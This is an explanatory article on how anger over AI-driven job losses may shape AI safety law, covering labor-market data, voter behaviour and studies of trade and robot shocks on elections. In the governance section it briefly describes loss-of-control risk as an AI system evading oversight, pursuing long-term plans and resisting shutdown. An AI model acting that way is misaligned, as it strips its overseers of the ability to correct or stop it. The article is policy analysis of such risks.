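# Political backlash from AI job losses and its effects on AI safety governance

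## Two predictions about AI job losses and AI safety law

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do a growing share of paid work, and voters, labor unions and politicians have begun to respond. Some are responding to displacement, the loss of jobs or tasks to machines, but many more are responding to the fear of it. They ask for retraining, income support, a slower rollout, and sometimes a stop to AI altogether. A smaller group of researchers, officials and campaigners wants rules against a different danger: that a very capable AI system could help someone kill large numbers of people or slip out of human control. Commentators disagree about how anger over jobs will affect those rules. Some expect it to force governments to regulate AI and slow it down. Others expect it to lead people to blame foreigners, fuel nationalism, and produce clumsy laws that make nobody safer.

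Anton Leicht's *AI Policy & Labor Politics* cites the power loom as an earlier machine that upset politics, setting off the Luddite revolt in early nineteenth-century England. Soldiers put the revolt down, but the wider movement of trade unions and socialists later founded the Labour Party. Today AI is more often compared to globalization. Michael Froman's *It's Déjà Vu All Over Again* (2026) finds the same concerns in both cases: fear for jobs, gains that seem to go to a few firms and investors, and a feeling of having lost control to people far away.

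### What AI safety governance consists of

AI safety governance means the laws, agreements and institutions that aim to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These are its main instruments:

- Testing: a developer or a government agency checks a model for dangerous abilities, such as guiding an amateur through making a virus, before the public can use it.
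- Disclosure: companies publish how they look for such dangers and what they do about them.
- Incident reporting: companies tell a public authority when a model causes serious harm or gets around its controls.
- Audits: outsiders check whether a company does what it has promised.
- Liability: courts make developers pay for the harm their models cause.
- Limits on development: governments set conditions for training more powerful models, or stop the training for a time.
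- Treaties: countries bind each other to the same precautions, so that none gains by dropping them.

A moratorium on data centers, which would temporarily ban building the warehouses of computers that AI runs on, is harder to classify. It counts as safety governance only if it changes how the most advanced AI is developed or used, and people disagree about whether it does.

Catastrophe and unemployment often appear in the same list of AI's risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts, divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, as summarized in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Malicious use includes biological weapons and cyberattacks. Malfunctions include loss of control, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) describes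 as a system evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown. Systemic risks include effects on the labor market, which the experts found to be mixed so far.

Job losses and catastrophic risks from AI need different remedies. AI puts people out of work by doing what its buyer paid for, so a model that passes every safety test can still replace call center workers. The harm spreads over many employers and several years, and a government can make up for part of it afterwards through unemployment benefits, wage insurance or cash. A catastrophe could start from one model and one user, and no payment would undo it. Most measures therefore address only one of the problems, as with retraining accountants or banning the release of models that help make biological weapons. Slowing the development of frontier AI is one of the few that address both, because it would delay the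 next model's effects on both employment and security. People worried about work and people worried about catastrophe could most easily agree on these few measures, which are also the most contested.

### Backlash and populism

Many people dislike AI without wanting the government to do anything in particular. *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America* (Lissner 2026) cites a Pew survey in which half of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI's spread in daily life. Such anxiety becomes backlash only when it turns into concrete political demands to restrict or punish, such as asking a county board to refuse a data center.

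Populism, on the left or the right, sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite, and AI has become a new target for both sides. *The rise of AI populism* (The Mining Journal, 2026) describes a September 2026 conference in Washington where the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon both demanded a stop to AI and attacked the corporate oligarchs behind it. They spoke of its risks to jobs and to the human species together. *AI populism's warning shots* (Jasmine Sun, 2026) describes people who believe billionaires made AI and pushed it onto an unwilling public, partly to lay off workers. These people care little whether chatbots are useful. Sun's examples range from local fights over data centers to the attempt on the life of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, though Sun notes that the attacker's motive was unclear.

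*The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, a reply to Sun, disputes that any of this is new. On its account, people see AI as one more extension of an already unfair economy, and "AI populism" is just populism. If the anger is about inequality in general, a well-made law on AI testing may do little to relieve it.

### The prediction that anger will bring regulation

Darrell West's *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (Brookings, 2025) describes a cycle that cars, television and the internet went through. Advocates promise wide benefits, problems pile up, the public calls for intervention, and policymakers respond with oversight. Politicians who dismiss the complaints lose credibility. West expects AI to follow the same course, and points to privacy intrusions, biased facial recognition and security breaches. His forecast is about public alarm in general, and job losses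 are not part of his argument. Others made that connection.

In *The Coming AI Backlash* (2026), Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that disruption from AI will have become personal for voters by the 2028 presidential election, because the abilities of leading models have been doubling about every four months. McGuire argues that even short-lived job losses will bring real hardship, and that arguments about national productivity will not console people who have lost their livelihoods. AI is already unpopular, with 26 percent of voters feeling positive about it and 46 percent negative. Both the left and the right are demanding rules, and state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025, including disclosure requirements, safety-testing mandates and moratoriums on data centers. McGuire concludes that neither near-zero federal regulation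 nor a "draconian pause" in AI development could survive that pressure. McGuire favors government testing before release, as with medicines, together with income support for displaced workers and a firm lead over China.

The Trump administration and its allies in Silicon Valley have made the usual objection to regulation, that it would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Lissner also doubts that this argument will move voters who have watched middle-class jobs disappear or who struggle to pay their electricity bills.

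Surveys already show public demand for AI rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a study of public opinion in several countries, found strong support for regulating AI and a general preference for safety over innovation and for public authority over self-regulation by companies. Some people in the AI safety field therefore see an opportunity. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in Transformer, argues that a broader base of support may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals. An anonymous forum post, *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, goes further and argues that because the populist movement is coming regardless, reformers and grassroots activists should work together to steer it.

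### The prediction that anger will bring scapegoats and bad law

Beatrice Magistro, Sophie Borwein and colleagues (2025) had already made a gloomier forecast in a *Foreign Affairs* essay with the same title as McGuire's, *The Coming AI Backlash*. They warned that politicians might respond to AI layoffs with tariffs and deportations, scapegoating groups that did not cause the losses. Their worry was mostly about politicians. When they surveyed 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023, respondents preferred retraining to every other policy and ranked regulating AI second, although many also supported barriers to immigration and trade.

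Magistro and colleagues give several reasons why a government would pass over the popular remedies. Retraining, regulation and a bigger safety net usually need new laws and often a lot of money, while a government can deport people under existing laws. Deportations and tariffs also give it numbers to show voters and someone to blame, since it is easier to be angry at a foreign worker than at technological progress. Promises of compensation tend to fade because the winners from a new technology have much less reason to help the losers once it is in place and they no longer need political consent. Deportations and tariffs then make the problem worse. With fewer immigrants, labor costs more, so employers have a stronger incentive to automate. Tariffs raise the cost of materials, which also pushes exposed industries toward automation. Voters who turn to the far right after an economic loss tend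 to stay there, so the mistake is hard to reverse.

Tariffs and deportations would leave frontier AI largely unchanged, so for AI safety the anger would be wasted. A newer version of the prediction is that the anger will reach AI but target the wrong part of it. In *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire*, Matthew Botvinick (2026) welcomes Americans' new awareness of AI safety and wants federal law urgently. Botvinick is a researcher at Yale and at the AI company Anthropic, and writes in a personal capacity. He sees much of the debate turning into mere indignation at symbols such as data centers and at the heads of AI companies, when it should have produced focused demands on the most critical points. In this account, the dominant theme of the 2026 midterm campaign was that a few corrupt oligarchs controlled the government.

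Others expect the demands themselves to be crude. The blog *Artificial Debates* argues that an opportunistic political force is more likely to notice the mood, build a professional movement around it and call for a ban, because a radical message spreads more easily than a moderate one. It calls it naive to expect people to ask for checks and sensible policymakers to supply them. The blog compares the likely result to Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol for thirteen years. Leicht has a similar fear about allies. The essay "Don't Build An AI Safety Movement", in Leicht's newsletter *Threading the Needle*, warns in its subtitle that the field is "summoning spirits it cannot control".

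McGuire partly shares this view, arguing that the longer serious policymaking is delayed, the more likely Congress is to legislate in haste after a crisis, with rules that fail to protect Americans and still cripple the industry. McGuire therefore sees regulation as almost certain, with its quality depending on timing. Magistro and colleagues also want governments to act before layoffs mount, while the better remedies still have wide support.

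### From a lost job to a safety law

Several things have to happen before a layoff can affect a dangerous AI model. Someone has to lose a job to AI, or fear losing one, and then resent it and blame somebody. A party or a union has to take up the complaint, and lawmakers have to turn it into law. That law then has to change how companies build and release frontier models. The process can stop at any of these steps, or lead to an outcome that neither camp expects.

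Job losses may not be as large as people expect. Teddy Tawil (2026) writes in *The AI Labor Debate* that AI could hollow out jobs, gradually reshape them, create entirely new ones, or do all three at once. Froman remarked in September 2026 that some fears about displacement had yet to come true. But *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, a ChinaTalk interview with Leicht, discusses why even a small amount of unemployment from AI could upend national politics, especially if AI agents replace junior office workers and break the path into a career.

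Grievance does not push everyone in the same political direction either. *What is Work For? (2026)* sorts workers into four profiles by what they value in a job. In two of these, Community and Status-Driven, workers who thought AI more likely to replace them also leaned further left on redistribution. The association was small (0.12 of a standard deviation in the Community group), and a correlation cannot show that fear of replacement caused the political views. Still, the finding fits poorly with the assumption that threatened workers simply move to the populist right.

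Political blame could fall on immigrants, with AI offered as the solution. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro et al., 2024) describes a proposal by the Parti Québécois, a nationalist party in Quebec, to replace immigrant labor with automation and robots. A party that won votes on such a program would have reason to want more AI sooner.

Parties and unions then decide how to respond to the complaint, if at all. *Meeting the Coming Wave (2026)*, a study of 33 parliaments, treats it as an open question whether parties will represent voters' preferences about AI and work at all. It also points out that AI changes supervision, monitoring and professional authority well before people lose their jobs, so unions may have more to say about the software that monitors their members than about layoffs. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, does not expect rampant populism everywhere. Leicht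 guesses that in the United States, Democrats will campaign against AI and big technology companies over jobs, while Republicans will defend their coalition by pointing to blue-collar hiring and good economic news.

Lawmakers can choose compensation, which makes up for losses after they occur, or restriction, which limits or slows the building or use of AI. They can also remove rules. The policy framework the White House released in March 2026 centered on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Many of the bills McGuire counts as signs of pressure were state bills.

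Even a strict law may do little to restrain frontier AI. A county that refuses a data center protects its own water and power supply, but the company can build in the next county. A national limit may slow the developers it covers while rivals abroad carry on, and the fear of falling behind can lead to racing, in which companies or countries cut safety efforts to keep up. Leicht expects the public to judge model releases and risk rules by their effect on jobs. In that case, a legislator considering a bill on testing AI models for biological weapons risks would first have to explain what it does for jobs.

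## How many jobs have gone, and when job loss moves votes

Official statistics show no large wave of unemployment from AI. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the US unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026 because people left the labor force, which shrank by 1 million over the year. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work, so it can miss displaced workers who retire early or give up looking. Hourly wages rose 3 percent over a year in which prices rose 3.7 percent, so voters can feel worse off even when unemployment is low, whether or not AI is a cause.

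### Young workers and call centers

The clearest sign of displacement is among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how open a job is to replacement by AI, whether or not anyone has lost it. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample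 grew by about 6 percent.

Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people rather than firing them. This makes the gap hard to see, because a company that leaves a junior post empty has no layoffs to announce, and a graduate whose application fails seldom learns whether AI was the reason.

AI may not be the main reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures as descriptive and note that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who concluded that AI adoption was not the main driver of falling early-career employment in Denmark. But the American declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist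 with them, which high interest rates or remote work would not explain. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody has shown how large a part.

Chatbots can do much of the work of call centers, but researchers who spoke to Fortune (2026) in May gave two reasons why call center jobs might last. The economist Emma Harrington suggested that AI could help offshore workers by removing the language barrier, which would make it easier for companies to hire abroad. Others, including the sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky, thought that AI's weaknesses would keep call centers in business.

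### Layoffs attributed to AI

Most headline figures for AI job losses come from employers' own explanations for layoffs. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They also estimated that construction jobs linked to data centers had grown by 319,000 more than the industry's normal trend since 2022. These gains don't cancel out the layoffs, because construction work ends when the building is finished and few laid-off marketing staff will become electricians. Using its own model, Goldman estimated AI's net drag on employment at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June, or roughly 130,000 a year.

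The number of job cuts blamed on AI varies widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, but only 1,265 in October. In November they blamed it for 28 percent of 75,321 cuts, or about 21,000, as Inland News Today reported in *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). A few large companies can dominate a month's total, and companies can change the reason they give, so these swings don't show that AI's usefulness changed as sharply. November's announcements came from consumer goods makers and insurers as well as technology firms, and some were plans for years ahead. Procter & Gamble, for instance, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger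 Report*.

Employers announced 41 percent fewer job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. More than half of that drop came from government, where cuts had been very heavy the year before. But the share attributed to AI grew, and the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), cited Challenger's figure of 142,393 such cuts for the year, about a fifth of the total.

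These attributions may overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. A company that says it is automating sounds better to investors than one that admits it hired too many people. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Oxford Economics analysts who suspected some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story". In New York State, employers planning mass layoffs must file a legal notice that includes a box to tick if AI is a cause. According to SoftwareSeni, a software company's blog, none of the 162 companies that had filed since March 2025 ticked it. But the counts leave out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people quit, which is where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found most of the effect. Companies also sometimes cut jobs to pay for their spending on AI, as Andy Challenger noted in April. A voter would be right to blame AI for such a layoff, even though AI didn't take over the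 work.

### What workers expect

American workers expect far more job loss from AI than has happened. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers in six waves for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper. They asked workers to estimate their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20 percent, with 25 percent among people who use AI at work and 18 percent among those who don't.

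Hartley and colleagues then compared occupations more and less exposed to AI as it spread, and found no statistically significant change in job postings or in moves from work into unemployment. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out anything close to mass displacement. These results contradict the payroll study less than they seem to, because a loss of openings for 23-year-olds may not show up in an average across all ages.

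The 20 percent figure is a mean, pulled up by a minority of workers who think their risk is high. More than half of the workers who don't use AI put their risk below 5 percent, while a tenth of those who do use it put theirs above 50 percent. Hartley and colleagues also compare a two-year risk from AI with a one-year risk of losing a job for any reason, which is between 13 and 18 percent in surveys. Over two years, that yearly risk would add up to between 24 and 33 percent. Even on a two-year basis, workers seem to expect AI to cause well over half of all job losses.

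Fear also rises with AI use. Among workers in the same broad occupation and demographic group, those who used AI ten more hours a week estimated the risk to be 3.2 points higher on average. People who used AI for programming or mathematics were more worried than people who used it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think workers learn what AI can replace by watching it do the central parts of their job. If so, anxiety could keep rising as AI spreads, even in years without layoffs.

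### How job loss reaches people who keep their jobs

The economist George Stigler observed in 1973 that economic fluctuations shift far more votes than the people directly hurt could account for, as the political scientist Andrew Hall recounts in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026). Hall cites recent estimates that each extra percentage point of unemployment reduces the vote share of the president's party by about one point. Among 1,000 voters, perhaps 600 are in the labor force, so one more point of unemployment puts six of them out of work. About three of those six probably voted for the governing party last time, but the party loses ten votes. More than six people will pass through unemployment over a year, so this calculation understates the direct effect, but most of the lost votes must still come from people who kept their jobs.

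Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg call their explanation "mecro-economic voting". They argue that people judge the national economy less by national statistics than by how people like themselves are doing, such as friends, neighbors and others of similar age and background. By this reasoning, an accountant with a secure job whose friends are losing theirs will think the economy is bad and vote accordingly. Hall applies this to AI, suggesting that parents with safe jobs may watch their adult children fail to find a first job, and social media may fill with stories of office workers losing their jobs.

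The pattern of losses matters as much as their number. When a factory closes, nearly everyone in town knows several people who lost their jobs. AI's losses are more diffuse, as Garekar (2026) points out in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, and a few scattered layoffs may not change how most people see the economy. The losses might still be concentrated by age and occupation, which would make them very visible to recent graduates and their families. If they fall mainly on educated city dwellers who already vote Democratic, a Republican president has fewer votes to lose among them, and the one-for-one estimate would be too high. Hall doubts that anyone can predict where the losses will fall, because complex office jobs bundle many tasks, some hard to automate, and simpler jobs may go first.

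### Hall's threshold

Hall argues that Americans were anxious about AI in May 2026 but that a populist backlash had not begun. Hall hypothesizes that it will start if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people have a clear story that AI is to blame. A two-point rise would lower the Republican share of the 2028 presidential vote by about two points, and a swing that size would have made Donald Trump lose in 2024. Hall calls the two-point threshold arbitrary and admits to speculating.

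Unemployment would have to rise from November's 4.0 percent to 6 percent. Economists in a Forecasting Research Institute survey, which Hall cites, forecast that level for 2030 if AI advances rapidly. Their central forecast was around 5 percent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned of 10 to 20 percent unemployment within five years, far outside the range from which anyone could extrapolate the effect on votes.

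The threshold seems weakest as a measure of AI's harm. If AI mainly closes off first jobs, some young people will stay in college or stop looking for work, and the unemployment rate will not count them. A two-point rise also indicates when a governing party is likely to lose, not when voters will demand restrictions on AI. They could vote out a president over a slump without mentioning AI. Demand for restrictions therefore has to depend mostly on Hall's second condition, the story. Employers already tell parts of that story when they announce layoffs, and Garekar reported in June as plain fact that AI had taken more than 115,000 jobs that year.

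Polls from the first months of 2026 support Hall's view that this had not yet become a voting issue. They measure salience, the weight an issue has when people vote or name the country's main problems. In January, David Shor's Blue Rose survey found that AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue but was still outside the top 20. In April, Fox News asked Americans to name their most important issue in their own words, and at most 1 percent can have said AI. People can dislike AI and say they want more regulation but still vote on other issues, and opinions of AI were already poor. In a February survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, cited by Garekar, only 17 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade.

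A question that allows only one answer may undercount concern about AI, though, because someone afraid of losing a job to AI could answer "jobs" or "the economy". These polls also predate the midterm campaign, so they can't show how much AI mattered to voters by November.

Opposition to data centers is harder for Hall to explain. By May 2026, calls for a moratorium were growing louder, and Graham Platner, a Senate candidate in Maine, promised to support "anything" that slowed construction. These concrete demands for restrictions came while unemployment was below 5 percent. Hall replies that they may stem more from local dislike of large buildings than from AI, and the complaints Garekar lists (noise, water, electricity bills) fit that explanation. A backlash against data centers evidently doesn't need a rise in unemployment. Hall's threshold could still hold for a national backlash over jobs,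 but that hasn't been tested.

### If the economy grows while jobs disappear

The estimate of one point of votes for one point of unemployment comes from ordinary recessions, in which output and employment fall together. AI companies are predicting rapid growth with mass unemployment, and Hall expects voters in that economy to be "furious about being shut out of a booming one". A recession hurts the rich as well, and Hall thinks the New Deal was possible partly because the financial elite had suffered along with farmers and the unemployed. In an AI boom, the owners would get visibly richer as others lost their jobs, which could make the swing in votes larger than in a recession with the same job losses. The swing could also be smaller, since people who keep their jobs and see their savings grow may reward the government, and data from past recessions can't show which effect would be stronger.

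Job losses from AI might come during a recession rather than a boom. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace one worker in eleven, but its economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns, according to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). If they do so again, unemployment could pass Hall's threshold quickly, but during a recession, when voters would have many other things to blame. The usual estimates would then be a better guide to the votes lost, and AI's part in the job losses would be harder to see.

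Hall gives two examples of economies that grew while workers lost jobs: the Industrial Revolution, whose politics took most of a century to settle, and the China shock, the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports. The China shock was much smaller than what AI companies predict, but it is recent enough that researchers have traced its effects on votes.

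## What trade and robot shocks did to elections

China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010, with the steepest growth after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. American towns that made the same goods lost jobs, and later became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress. This doesn't prove that imports changed votes, because a town that makes furniture differs in many ways from a town with a hospital and a university, and its voters might have moved to the right anyway. Most research on trade, robots and elections uses some version of a method economists have for dealing with much of this problem.

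### Measuring a town's exposure

Chinese imports hit some industries much harder than others, and each town had its own mix of industries before the imports came. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, combine these two facts. They divide the mainland United States into commuting zones, which are clusters of counties that share a labor market, and calculate the exposure of each zone j as

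ΔIPⱼ = Σₖ (Lⱼₖ / Lⱼ) × ΔIPₖ

Lⱼₖ / Lⱼ is the share of the zone's workers employed in industry k in 2000. ΔIPₖ is the nationwide rise in Chinese import penetration in that industry, meaning the growth in American imports from China divided by the size of the American market in 1991. The formula multiplies each industry's rise by its share of local jobs and adds up the results.

Suppose that penetration rose by 11 percentage points in furniture and 1 point in processed food. Two invented towns, Oakfield and Millbrook, each have a fifth of their workers in factories:

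| Industry | Rise in import penetration | Share of Oakfield's jobs | Share of Millbrook's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 11 points | 7% | 2% |
| Processed food | 1 point | 13% | 18% |
| Services | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| **Exposure** | | **0.90 points** | **0.40 points** |

Oakfield's exposure is more than twice the other town's, even though both have the same number of factory jobs, because more of Oakfield's factory workers make furniture. Autor and colleagues rely mainly on differences of this kind. They control for each zone's share of manufacturing jobs, and in most of the analysis also for its region, education, age structure, racial makeup and earlier presidential votes. The half-point gap in exposure between the invented towns is about as large as the real gap between congressional districts at the 75th and 25th percentiles.

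Imports can also rise for reasons unrelated to China. In a housing boom, Americans buy more furniture from everyone, so Chinese imports and Oakfield's payrolls grow together and the imports seem to do no harm. Autor and colleagues therefore use an instrument, a second variable that moves with exposure but should have no other connection to local politics. Their instrument is the growth of Chinese imports, industry by industry, in eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If Chinese furniture imports rise sharply there too, the cause is probably a change in Chinese factories rather than in American demand. They predict each zone's exposure from the foreign figures and its older employment pattern, then compare the predicted exposure with changes in local politics. The results could still be misleading if demand boomed in all the rich countries at once.

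The method measures only differences between places, so if Chinese competition had shifted every American voter by the same amount, the estimated effect would be zero.

### American politics after the China shock

These main estimates compare a place at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually want an absolute value of about 2 or more before they rule out chance.

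| Outcome | Difference in the more exposed place | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News share of the cable news audience, 2004–2012 | +5 points | 2.0 |
| Campaign donations from liberal donors, 2002–2010 | +35% | 2.3 |
| Campaign donations from moderate donors, 2002–2010 | +12% | 1.2 |
| Campaign donations from conservative donors, 2002–2010 | +23% | 1.7 |
| Turnout in House elections, 2002–2010 | +2.6 points | 2.7 |
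| Republican share of the House vote, 2002–2010 | −0.5 points | −0.2 |
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House, 2002–2010 | +12 points | 2.0 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2008 | +0.9 points | 1.9 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2016 | +1.0 points | 1.9 |

Republicans became much more likely to win House seats in exposed districts, even though their share of the vote there did not grow. Autor and colleagues suggest that Republicans gained votes in competitive districts, where a few points decide the seat, and lost votes in districts that were safe for either party. That would explain both results, but the separate estimates for competitive and safe districts are all imprecise.

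The extra Republican seats went to the party's right wing. By 2016 a more exposed district was 13 percentage points more likely to have elected a conservative Republican, with ideology measured by who donated to the winner's campaign. Most of the losses were among moderate Democrats. Most of the shift in viewers to Fox News had happened by 2008, but the gain in Republican seats appeared only in 2010, the year of the Tea Party wave, when the surge in imports was already ending. Economic damage can evidently take years to change who holds office, perhaps because a candidate has to campaign on it first.

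The same shock helped conservative Republicans in counties where most adults were non-Hispanic White and liberal Democrats in other counties. In those other counties, a more exposed place was 21.5 points more likely to elect a liberal Democrat by 2016, almost entirely at the expense of moderate Democrats. Republicans gained overall because there were far more majority-White districts, and because replacing a moderate Democrat with a liberal one doesn't change the party's number of seats. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of false positives, but they had a reason to do it, since Pew surveys showed that White Americans had moved right since 2004 while other Americans had moved left.

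They offer two explanations for the split, but the data can't separate them. Import competition reduced local tax revenue and put more people on government benefits, so groups may have competed harder for public money and turned to politicians they saw as their champions. Or hardship may have strengthened people's attachment to an ethnic or national group, which politicians then exploited.

Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive", which seems right because many of their t-statistics are close to 2. They also say it would be unwarranted to treat the China shock as the original cause of American polarization, which began decades earlier. A study by Che and colleagues found the opposite effect in presidential elections between 1992 and 2008, when Republican candidates did worse in exposed counties. Autor and colleagues think the results differ because that study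 covers an earlier period and mixes elections with and without a sitting president on the ballot. The Loop's *How trade matters for political outcomes* argues that Western economies have since adjusted to Chinese competition, so the shock can't explain more recent politics.

### Western Europe and Brexit

Most American elections offer two parties, so an angry voter who rejects one has little choice but the other. Most western European countries offer more options, including parties of the radical right. Colantone and Stanig (2017), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, studied 76 elections in 15 of these countries between 1988 and 2007. Their exposure formula is nearly the same as the American one but measures growth in Chinese imports in euros per worker, and their instrument is Chinese imports to the United States. Between 2001 and 2006, Chinese imports grew by 141 euros per worker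 in a European region at the 10th percentile and by 1,608 euros in one at the 90th.

To measure each district's shift, they scored every party's manifesto by comparing the number of nationalist claims with the number of opposing claims, then averaged the scores, weighted by each party's vote share. That average can rise when a party becomes more extreme without gaining voters, so they also tracked the median voter's position and the vote share of the more nationalist parties. Districts in regions with a larger import shock moved toward nationalist parties and toward the right in general, and gave more votes to the radical right.

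These voters had lost from an open economy. The left had traditionally promised to tax the winners and compensate the losers, but Colantone and Stanig argue that this promise was no longer credible, because companies can move to countries with lower taxes and politicians can break their word once trade is open. Radical-right parties instead offered protection from imports, often with lower taxes and a smaller welfare state. This plausibly explains why factory workers would vote for parties that want to cut their benefits, but the regional results can't confirm it because they show only where votes moved.

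Colantone and Stanig found the same pattern in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. *Global Competition and Brexit* (2018) reports that support for Leave was higher in regions hit harder by Chinese imports. Neither the number of immigrants in a region nor the number of new arrivals predicted its Leave vote. Only immigration from countries that had recently joined the EU was positively associated with support for Leave. Regions that had lost jobs to Chinese imports were therefore voting in a referendum where immigration was a central theme of the Leave campaign.

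### Industrial robots

Robots are a closer comparison to AI than imports are, since no foreign country has to be involved. Frey, Berger and Chen adapted the formula to the 2016 presidential election in *Political machinery* (2018). They replaced import penetration with the increase in robots per thousand workers in each industry between 2011 and 2015, again multiplied by the industry's share of local jobs. They compared exposure with the change in each county's Republican vote from Mitt Romney in 2012 to Donald Trump in 2016.

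Without controls, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure swung 1.3 points further to Trump than one at the 25th. With a full set of controls, and comparing only counties in the same state, the difference shrinks to about 0.4 points. With the preferred instrument, it is about 0.9 points, close to the effect of the China shock on presidential votes.

That instrument is weaker than the one in the trade studies. It uses each area's 1980 mix of industries instead of its recent one, so a town's recent troubles can't distort the measure, but it still relies on American robot purchases. If the industries that bought robots were also going through some other upheaval between 2011 and 2015, the instrument wouldn't remove the effect of that upheaval. Frey and colleagues also tried a version based on robots in ten European countries, which would be more convincing. It worked in the simpler comparisons,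 but once they controlled for manufacturing, it barely predicted American exposure and the estimate became too imprecise to be useful.

They also calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan if the increase in exposure to robots had been 10 percent smaller. If it had been 95 percent smaller, she would also have won Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency, though her margin in Pennsylvania would have been only 0.01 percent of the vote. The calculation assumes that robots had no effect on counties that weren't exposed to them, which a comparison between counties can't test. In a separate note, Autor and colleagues calculated that halving the China shock would have given Clinton the same three states. Both results can be right, because Trump won each of these states by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that moved votes there could have decided the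 election.

Trump had barely mentioned technology in the campaign. Frey and colleagues suggest that his promise to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs implied restricting automation, because machines had taken many of those jobs, but they doubt that many voters noticed this implication.

Comparing regions can also hide the effects of automation, because the winners and losers often live in the same place. The votes of an engineer who programs robots and a welder who has lost work to them can cancel out in the regional total. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) therefore measured each person's exposure, in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

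Anelli and colleagues measured each person's exposure to robots by estimating which occupations that person would probably have had in the labor market before the robots came. They combined those probabilities with how easily machines could do each occupation and how fast the person's country was adding robots. A measure based on current jobs would have missed some of the people robots had harmed. A man who lost his assembly-line job to robots and now delivers parcels would seem safe from them, and so would his son who never got a factory job. People with higher exposure gave more support to the radical right, even after the study controlled for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, fear of losing status and exposure to globalization.

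An earlier version, *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), covers 14 countries and asks why these voters didn't turn left. Other researchers had found that workers at risk from automation want more redistribution, which should help left-wing parties. Yet those parties didn't gain from exposure to robots, and the mainstream left may have lost votes. Anelli and colleagues suggest that people doubted governments could still afford generous promises, and that the main parties had become too similar on welfare. Automation had also weakened the unions that had linked factory workers to the left. People more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics, which would make a party that attacks the whole system more attractive.

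### Why surveys often miss the effect

Surveys often find that workers in threatened industries hold the same opinions as everyone else, which is not what we would expect if lost jobs drive these votes. *Anti-Globalization Sentiment* (Bisbee and Rosendorff, 2024) describes this as a persistent puzzle. Some American studies found that racism, or White voters' fear of losing their status, predicted support for Trump much better than economic losses did. Many specialists concluded that people's opinions on trade have little to do with their own economic interests.

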